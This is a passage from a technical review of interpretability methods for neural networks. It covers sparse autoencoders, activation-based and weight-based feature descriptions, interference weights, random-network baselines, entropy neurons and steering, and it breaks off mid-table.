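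In their tests on two models that turn text into vectors, pairs of autoencoders trained on five different sources shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. The theory fits the suggestion that refusal was too rare in web text. It also implies that a much larger autoencoder trained on web text might find refusal, which Kissane and colleagues didn't test. But under the theory, an autoencoder of any size can't separate two atoms that always occur together in its training text.

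The obvious remedy is to train the autoencoder on text from the relevant domain. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes adding a second autoencoder, which found features for chemical compounds and types of reaction that a general one might miss, but needed more than 50 million tokens. However, in a test on words with several meanings, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that training on the test's own domain gave higher precision but lower recall than training on general text.

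Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain which features appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) links features for particular languages to the training text, which was 74 per cent English. Yet English and the four other languages in that text had fewer such features than the remaining languages, the reverse of what we would expect from frequency alone.

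### What the strongest inputs leave out

Even with data from the right source, someone who looks only at the top-activating examples sees very little of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in ImageNet's validation set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

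| Images included | Share of the dataset | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has more than eight times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10 per cent of images account for 39 per cent of it, compared with 12 per cent in the first layer. The totals include harmful effects on the network's predictions as well as helpful ones.

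The weaker activations may also follow a different pattern. Neuron 136 in one of ResNet50's last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. The label "snow" would be correct for all of its top images but would leave out the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation strength, but the kind of bird varies with the strength.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a similar change in the supposedly most interpretable neurons of two layers. The labels usually fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations, but many images from the top 1 or 5 per cent showed quite different things. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted these wider sets better than labels for complex concepts did.

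One response is to label each part of the activation range separately, as *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) proposes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that some parts of the range got vague labels, such as "sky or blue", that were the same for most neurons. But blocking lower parts of the range changed the network's predictions about as much as blocking the highest part, so the vague labels don't mean that the network ignores those activations.

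Investigators who want to see a unit's whole range of activations should group pictures by activation level as well as by rank. If a unit is almost inactive on 90 per cent of pictures, then nine of ten equal-sized groups formed by rank will contain only near-zero activations. Ten pictures with activations between 0.7 and 0.8 are much more likely than ten from those nine groups to show that unit g responds to car fronts.

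### Units that respond to what is missing

Some units are more active when a concept is absent. Let d(x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly picture x shows a dog, and suppose a unit computes

h(x) = max( 0, c(x) − d(x) ).

The activation of unit h is 1 for a cat and 0 for a teapot or a dog. It is also 0 for a cat beside a dog, because the dog cancels the cat's effect. If no picture in the collection shows both animals, h has the same activations as a simple cat detector, and even sampling the whole range of activations won't reveal the difference.

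Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in a given context, if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Ordinary methods tend to miss this. Top-activating examples and standard feature visualisations contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses the unit, and attribution maps can mark only what is in the image. Replacing negative values with zero also hides suppression, because a dog that suppresses the unit can then produce the same activation as a teapot that has no effect on it.

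Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the inputs that minimize a unit's activation before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Before that replacement, the value of h is −1 for a dog and 0 for a teapot. They also calculate attribution maps for a class on pictures of other classes. If a network uses the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for "Irish setter", an "Irish setter" map on a picture of a spaniel should mark the snout as evidence against that class.

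To test this on real networks, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image, either a random patch or one of those that activated the unit least. The table gives the average activations, followed by the number of units for which the two kinds of patch had significantly different effects.

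| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Units affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

Suppression is clearly common, but the counts don't show that each unit has a missing concept that a person could name. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches because they gave low activations, so we should expect most of them to lower the activation more than random patches do. The definition requires only some decrease in some context, and a "concept" can be any family of inputs with the same effect. Hesse and colleagues illustrate several units with three patches each, picked by hand from eight, and the full sets for two of those units show a mixture of things.

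In the clearest examples, a unit responds to one class and is suppressed by features of a similar one. One unit is active for Border Collies and suppressed by parts of Leonbergers. This suppression would help a network distinguish the two breeds, but someone who labelled the unit "Border Collie" could easily overlook it.

### Training data, data in use, or neither

An investigator who can sample the data that the network will process in use can estimate how often an explanation predicts the unit correctly there, whatever the training data were. The investigator could then claim, for example, that the label "cats" agrees with this unit on about 95 per cent of pictures from a particular website. If cats and fur always occur together on that website, the sample can't show which of them the unit responds to, but the distinction doesn't affect predictions there. An investigator who measures the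 error separately for each kind of picture can also calculate the average error for a different mixture of those kinds, though a new kind would need its own test. For example, if the error is 0 on pets and 0.8 on car fronts, a source with 70 per cent pets and 30 per cent car fronts will have an average error of 0.24.

Someone who knows the training data can judge what the network had an opportunity to learn and which rival explanations to test. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then used a standard technique to stop the network from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they added patches to malignant lesions, the network still classified only 17 per cent of them correctly, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy.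 Correcting for both shortcuts raised the figure to 43 per cent. Anyone who knew which training pictures had patches could have predicted both, but would have had to test the network to find out whether it used them.

With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator needs to know the autoencoder's training text as well as the model's. Otherwise, they can conclude little from a missing feature. The web-text autoencoder had no clear feature for refusal, although the model had a refusal direction. In either case, the investigator cannot tell from the training data how common each kind of input will be in use, or how a unit will respond to input that was not in that data.

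An investigator who knows neither source can make claims only about the inputs tested. One car front that strongly activates the unit refutes the claim that it responds only to cats, and no number of cat pictures can establish that claim. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets. Agreement between very different datasets makes it less likely that a pattern is specific to one of them, but it does not put a numerical limit on the error on other data.

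For language models, another option is to have the model generate text to replace its unknown training data. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes training autoencoders on such text. The features of these autoencoders were more consistent between runs than those of autoencoders trained on collections of instructions, but less consistent than those of autoencoders trained on ordinary web text.

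## What do the weights reveal that activations do not?

An investigator who has no pictures of cars could still suspect that unit g responds to cars if it has a large weight from an earlier windscreen detector. But to read the weights this way, the investigator must know what the earlier units detect and which of their many connections matter.

### Curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, made an early and unusually thorough case for one explanation. They studied ten neurons in a layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves, and divided the claim that these neurons "detect curves" into four parts:

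- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: between them, they cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the optimisation objective rewarded variety. Cammarata and colleagues also looked at images from the whole range of activations for neuron 3b:379. The strongest activations came from well-formed curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values, which the network then replaced with zero, came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

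Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images he labelled as curves made up most of the high activations, but high activations were so rare that most curves in the dataset seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. When the team weighted images by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total, which leaves a lot unexplained for a neuron with supposedly only one function. The team attributed the rest to misfires and labelling errors, since many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves.

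With drawn curves, researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and changing the colour made little difference. However, barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The explanation is therefore much less reliable for inputs chosen to produce misleading activations.

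The weights helped most in showing what caused a neuron to fire. Many of the images that most activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone looking only at those images might have called it a clock detector. Multiplying each of the previous layer's activations by its weight shows how much each earlier neuron contributed to 3b:379's activation. When Cammarata and colleagues made pictures of these contributions, they saw curves.

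In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team worked out the neurons' algorithm from the weights and used it to build an artificial network by hand. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves across a range of angles and radii roughly as the originals did. This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to produce that behaviour. It doesn't rule out a rare second function, because anyone who missed one in the weights would also leave it out of the copy, and a test on drawn curves might not expose the difference.

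Reading the weights also depends on having the right units. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

### A connection in two parts

Curve detectors are only a few layers from the image, and many of the neurons that feed them have a clear meaning. In a language model, most neurons have several meanings, so in *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the weights of transcoders instead.

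A language model such as GPT-2 keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A transcoder imitates one kind of layer with thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, e, which determines what it responds to in the stream, and a decoder vector, d, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature j to a later feature i at token t is therefore

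a_j(t) × (d_j · e_i),

where a_j(t) is the activation of feature j. The part in brackets is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose d_j is (2, 1) and e_i is (3, −1). Their dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If feature j has an activation of 0.4, it contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 to feature i, and if it is inactive it contributes nothing. The dot product is the same for every text, so an investigator can calculate it without any data.

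However, the formula covers only the direct path at a single token. Attention, which passes information between tokens, provides other paths, and the model also rescales the stream between layers. A more accurate version inserts a matrix between d_j and e_i to account for these steps. This matrix depends on the text, so the second part of the formula is no longer fixed.

### Descriptions from weights

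Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the fixed part in WeightLens, a method that needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write its descriptions of features. It works through the layers from first to last and describes each feature with a list of tokens.

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the vector with which the model represents each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with exceptionally high scores become candidates. For GPT-2 the threshold is 4 standard deviations from the mean, and for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it is 4.5.
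2. It calculates the fixed connection from every feature in the earlier layers. If a connection is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
3. It runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all" shows why the method needs the second and third steps. Its highest-scoring tokens in the first step are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it has a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose own highest-scoring tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". In the text "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature contributes 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, almost as much as the 8.91 from the word itself.

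The third step must remove many false candidates. Even if the connections from a layer of 16,000 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 of them would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. For example, a feature in layer 21 that responds to insects living on plants has a strong connection from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions. Testing the tokens one at a time removes this connection from the description.

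The third step can also remove correct candidates. Neuronpedia, an online collection of feature descriptions, describes feature 9607 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B as "snippets of python code using matplotlib" (a plotting library), based on texts that strongly activate the feature. WeightLens instead finds a direct connection from the token "receptor", which the description doesn't mention. That token activates the feature on its own and appears in many of the texts that activate it most strongly.

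WeightLens also finds a strong connection from a layer 2 feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted", as we would expect for code that draws graphs. It discards these words because neither activates feature 9607 on its own. Its description therefore mentions receptors but leaves out plotting. The description based on activations includes plotting but doesn't mention receptors, so comparing the two would show that both are incomplete.

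### Are the descriptions better?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues score descriptions with FADE, a set of four automatic tests that use a language model as judge and give scores from 0 to 1.

- Clarity: do texts written to match the description activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do?
- Responsiveness: among ordinary texts, do those that match the description activate the feature more strongly?
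- Purity: are the texts that activate the feature mostly ones that match the description?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activation change how often the described concept appears in the model's output?

The following table gives average scores over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, based on about 250 features per layer. MaxAct* is an activation-based method that gives a language model 15 of the 1,000 texts that most activate a feature.

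| Test | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens names tokens known to activate the feature, so its higher clarity is unsurprising. Its lower purity means that features often respond to things its descriptions omit, such as the plotting code. Faithfulness is close to zero for all three methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy in the model, since other features can compensate for a change to one.

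WeightLens also leaves most features in the newer models without a description. It found at least one validated token for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond only to a word in a particular context. Activation-based descriptions of the features that WeightLens couldn't describe also scored poorly, so those features seem hard to explain with either method.

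### Finding the cause of an activation

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues combine weights with activations in a second method, CircuitLens. It starts with 100 texts that activate the feature, drawn from the whole range of activations. For each text, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed through attention and blanks out those that contributed little.

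Examining the weights helps when a feature is active on a token that isn't the reason for the activation. One feature in layer 21 is often active on words such as "and", "our" and "in" in passages about anatomy. A list of its highest activations would highlight those words, and the reader would have to guess what they had in common. The contributions to the feature come from earlier features for body parts, joints and medical procedures.

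CircuitLens then groups the texts by what caused the activation. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that contributed to the activation. The similarity of two texts is the number of causes on both lists divided by the number on either list. If the causes are A, B and C for one text and B, C and D for another, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A language model describes each group of similar texts and then combines the descriptions.

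The grouping can separate meanings that a few top-activating examples would miss. Features in layer 7 had an average of 4.5 groups, compared with 1.05 in layer 0. But the number of groups depends on how similar two texts must be to be grouped together, so it is not a count of meanings. A feature for colours had a single group at one setting. At a stricter setting, it had separate groups for white clothes and for green or black boxes and bags, and a grey mouse fitted neither.

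CircuitLens still needs data, and the amount makes a large difference. The next table again gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The features were apparently not all the same as in the previous table, so scores in the two tables are not directly comparable. All the CircuitLens descriptions here also use the output tokens that the feature made more likely.

| Method | Size of dataset | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
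|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens and WeightLens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where both methods used the same large dataset and chose texts from the highest activations. Knowing the causes improved clarity by 0.19, responsiveness by 0.07 and purity by only 0.02. On the small dataset, adding tokens from the weights raised every score. With about a hundredth of the data, the combination scored higher than MaxAct* on clarity but much lower on responsiveness and purity. The weights therefore made up for only some of the missing data. Part of the gap may come from the choice of texts, because CircuitLens sampled all activation levels on the small dataset and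 only the highest on the large one.

### Connections that don't matter

Some strong connections are a side effect of how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the features can't all be at right angles to each other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how this creates connections between unrelated features.

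In one small artificial network, groups of five features share two dimensions, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each vector has a length of 1, its dot product is 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The network is supposed to reproduce each feature separately, so every connection between different features is interference, which exists only because there are fewer dimensions than features.

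Ignoring small connections does not always remove interference. In a more realistic toy network, which squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions, useful connections and interference overlapped in size. Training the same kind of network twice from different random starts can help to separate them, because useful connections tend to reappear more often than interference does, but few people could afford to do this with a large language model.

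*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports clear cases of interference weights in a single-layer language model. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the next token should be "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the model's training text. It would be wrong to interpret this weight as something the model had learned. The weight has almost no effect in practice because other connections outweigh it.

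A connection's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would rise without it. The connection to "utions" is slightly harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". The connection to "E" comes second when connections are ranked by effectiveness instead of size.

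Large connections are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections favour the beginnings of Chinese characters, as expected. In other cases, even connections that matter are hard to interpret individually. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its strongest positive connections come from positions in the text, and a second path almost exactly cancels their effect. The connection from the line-break token is weak. The feature picks out line breaks because other kinds of blank space have strongly negative connections to it, so input from the surrounding code activates it only at a line break.

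Removing interference left far more connections than a person could read. The tiny model has only 2.9 million parameters, but there are about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 per cent with very little increase in loss, and 85 per cent with a moderate increase, but that would still leave about 50 million. They suspect that choosing better features would help more than finding a better way to rank connections.

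### The correction brings the data back

One proposed correction, called target-weighted expected residual attribution or TWERA, multiplies each fixed connection by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

TWERA = (d_j · e_i) × average(a_j × a_i) / average(a_i).

The averages are over all tokens in a dataset. In the earlier example, the connection was 5. Suppose that on every token where feature i is active, its activation is 1, and that feature j has an activation of 0.4 on half of those tokens and 0 on the rest. The ratio of averages is then 0.2, so the corrected connection is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the two features are never active together, the corrected connection is 0.

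This removes many connections that never have an effect, but it makes the result depend on the dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to it for this reason, noting that the corrected connections can differ greatly from the original weights. The measures in the tiny model also depend on the dataset. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as they used to train the model.

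A similar correction would defeat the purpose of reading unit g's weights. The strong connection from the windscreen detector to g might be the only sign that g responds to cars. In a collection of images of household pets, the windscreen detector is never active, so the correction would reduce the connection to 0 and remove that sign. The investigator can't tell from that collection whether the connection is interference or an important part of what g does.

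This doesn't matter if g will only ever process pictures of pets. But an auditor who expects unusual or hostile inputs can't ignore the connection, because even interference affects the output on some inputs. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention the hypothesis that interference contributes to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. They think it likely that people investigating a model's goals can mostly ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced.

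WeightLens avoids this dependence by testing tokens on their own, but it misses features that need context. An investigator could also use a strong connection to decide which inputs to create. In this case, they could find or draw a picture of a windscreen and measure g's activation. They wouldn't need a representative dataset to find out whether g responds to that picture.

### Would an untrained network score as well?

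Descriptions can do well in tests even when the weights contain nothing that the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) One version had its normal trained weights, and three had random ones:

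- the weights from before training began;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each part of the network;
- the same kind of random weights, except that the vectors representing tokens at the input and output kept their trained values.

A control run kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The word "cat" then had a different vector at each occurrence, so no feature could reliably respond to it.

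For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features chosen at random. It then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of texts. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models. Several standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations also gave similar results for trained and random networks.

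An autoencoder could find a feature for "cat" in a network that had learned nothing about cats, because random weights may preserve structure already present in text. Suppose the vector for a token is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties and D converts them into a vector. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz, which changes the directions that represent the properties but leaves z the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs in artificial data that random networks can make their activations sparser than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more.

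The descriptions of features in random networks can be accurate. If a feature is active on "cat" and nothing else, the description "the word cat" predicts its activations perfectly, whether or not the network has been trained, so the explanation is reliable for prediction. But it would be a mistake to treat its high score as evidence that the network had learned a concept. If 80 per cent of features in a trained network and 75 per cent in a random one get good descriptions, a good description is only very weak evidence of learning.

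An investigator with access to the weights can compare the trained network with a random one by randomising the weights and repeating the analysis, although this means training another autoencoder. The results also depend on how the weights are randomised. On several measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained network's than the original untrained weights did. Training also changes the size of the weights, so a comparison with the untrained weights alone could make training look more important than it was.

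To look for a difference that the scores did not show, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things. It tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept, because the control had high entropy throughout.

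Some earlier studies did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite one on single-layer language models, which fits the larger difference they found in their own smallest models, and one on networks trained on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training. They suggest that language may be unusual because words already correspond to sparse, meaningful concepts, whereas an important situation in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

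The paper's results come from one family of models and one collection of text, and the paper doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in a trained network. Two sets of 100 features can also have similar average scores even if one contains a few features that only training could produce. To show that a particular feature is one of these, an investigator would need evidence about that feature, such as which earlier features activate it.

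## Is it necessary to know what a unit does to the output?

Incoming weights and earlier features help to explain why a unit activates, but the unit's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights. Suppose the cat unit has a twin with the same incoming weights, so both have an activation of c(x) on every picture. The original adds 3 × c(x) to the network's score for "tabby", while the twin's outgoing weights are all zero. "Cats" is a perfect explanation of what activates either unit, but only removing the original would change how the network classifies cats. You couldn't discover this difference even from a complete record of the two units' activations, because the activations are identical.

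How often this matters in trained networks is an empirical question, and answering it requires interventions.

### An audit of GPT-2 XL's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of these descriptions, drawn at random from the top 0.6 per cent, all of which had scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

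The first test treated each description as a claim about when the neuron activates. To check for false positives, another language model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. The description was wrong about any of these that left the neuron inactive. The check for false negatives used strings from a large body of text that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

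On average, only 64 per cent of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the description. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, but Yan and colleagues swap the two names.) The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

The original scores were so much higher because each came from only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. With so few random texts, a description that is much too broad can still get a high score.

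The second test is whether the neurons have the causal role that their descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers rerun this prompt but replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the expected answer.

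Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They swapped groups of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4's descriptions linked most confidently to the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as the same number of random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by a simple correlation between their activations and the presence of the concept.

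The last comparison is the most informative. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's causal effect. So the activations contained useful information about which neurons mattered, but the written descriptions left most of it out. However, the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. A neuron that does a small part of a shared computation would also fail this test, so the result doesn't show that individual neurons do nothing.

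### Describing a unit by its effects

If descriptions based on activating texts leave out a unit's effects on the output, one remedy is to base the descriptions on those effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Both produce a list of tokens, which a language model uses to write the description.

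- VocabProj multiplies the vector that a feature adds to the residual stream by the model's final matrix, which turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token. The tokens with the highest and lowest results are the ones that the feature should promote and suppress. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no data.
- TokenChange fixes the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it is an intervention, so it includes whatever later layers do with the feature.

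They compared these with descriptions based on the most activating texts, for about 12,000 neurons and sparse autoencoder features in four language models. They tested each description in two ways. In the input-based test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output-based test, the model under study continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge, also a language model, saw the three sets of text and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

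Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input-based test, and the other two kinds did better on the output-based test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combinations scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than the best single method. The exception was one of the Llama models, for which a more elaborate activation-based method came first on the input-based test. That method writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

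Evidence about a unit's effect on outputs can help to predict its activations. Part of the gain could come from length, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include an activating token. But evidence about outputs can also complement evidence about activations. For example, one feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Neither fact alone would suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but the two together do.

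The researchers read both kinds of description for 100 features to see how often they agreed. They were similar for 41 features. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output-based description was more general, and for 13 they had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

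Knowing a feature's effects can also help find inputs that activate it. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its dataset activated them, and wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may be due to the number of attempts. The results still show that a feature can look dead because the dataset lacks the right input.

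### Neurons that make a model less confident

A list of promoted tokens poorly describes a unit that affects all tokens at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large outgoing weights, but they write almost entirely to directions in the residual stream that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. Just before applying that matrix, the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size, and entropy neurons affect the output through this rescaling.

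In a toy model of this effect, the stream has three numbers, and the last step rescales it to a length of 5. After rescaling, the first number is the logit for token A, the second is the logit for token B, and the third is unused. If the stream is (4, 3, 0), its length is already 5, so the logits are 4 and 3 and the model gives A a probability of 73 per cent. If an entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third number, the stream's length becomes 13, and rescaling multiplies every number by 5/13. The logits shrink to about 1.54 and 1.15, so A is still the most likely token, but its probability falls to 60 per cent.

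To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the rescaling factor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the factor made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it changed the effect on loss substantially, in some cases removing most of that effect. The researchers also found similar neurons in several other models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama.

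Repeated text shows how the activations of such a neuron could mislead. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice, GPT-2 Small becomes much more confident the second time. The activation of one entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, also rises, and it falls again if researchers disable the attention heads that detect repetition. The neuron limits the model's confidence, and keeping its activation at the average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent. The study did not collect descriptions based on activations, but someone who saw only the activations might call the neuron a repetition detector and assume that it helps the model continue the passage.

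The neuron seems to work as a hedge. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong.

We would also learn little about this neuron from VocabProj, because it relies on the same final matrix, through which the neuron's output has almost no effect. TokenChange would detect the effect, but a list of tokens is an awkward way to express a loss of confidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with features that are hard to describe in words.

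Even the sign of a weight can suggest the wrong effect. Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of neuron that shifts the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. One of these, in Pythia 410M, moves the predictions closer to the overall frequencies, even though its outgoing weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This happens because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

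### Which features are good for steering?

Steering means changing a unit's activation to influence what a model writes. It gives a practical test of whether knowing what activates a feature tells us what the feature can do. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) calculated two scores for features in Gemma-2 models. Both scores start with the 20 tokens that a feature should promote most according to its weights, as in VocabProj.

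The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked token on the list and calculate

(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is its rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without amplification. If the intervention makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

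Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In early layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In roughly the last third of the layers the pattern was reversed, and in the middle both scores were low. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word, rather than write about primary things. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

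Arad and colleagues then tested features on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for being fluent, following instructions and including the desired concept. The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA trains a small number of additional weights for each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
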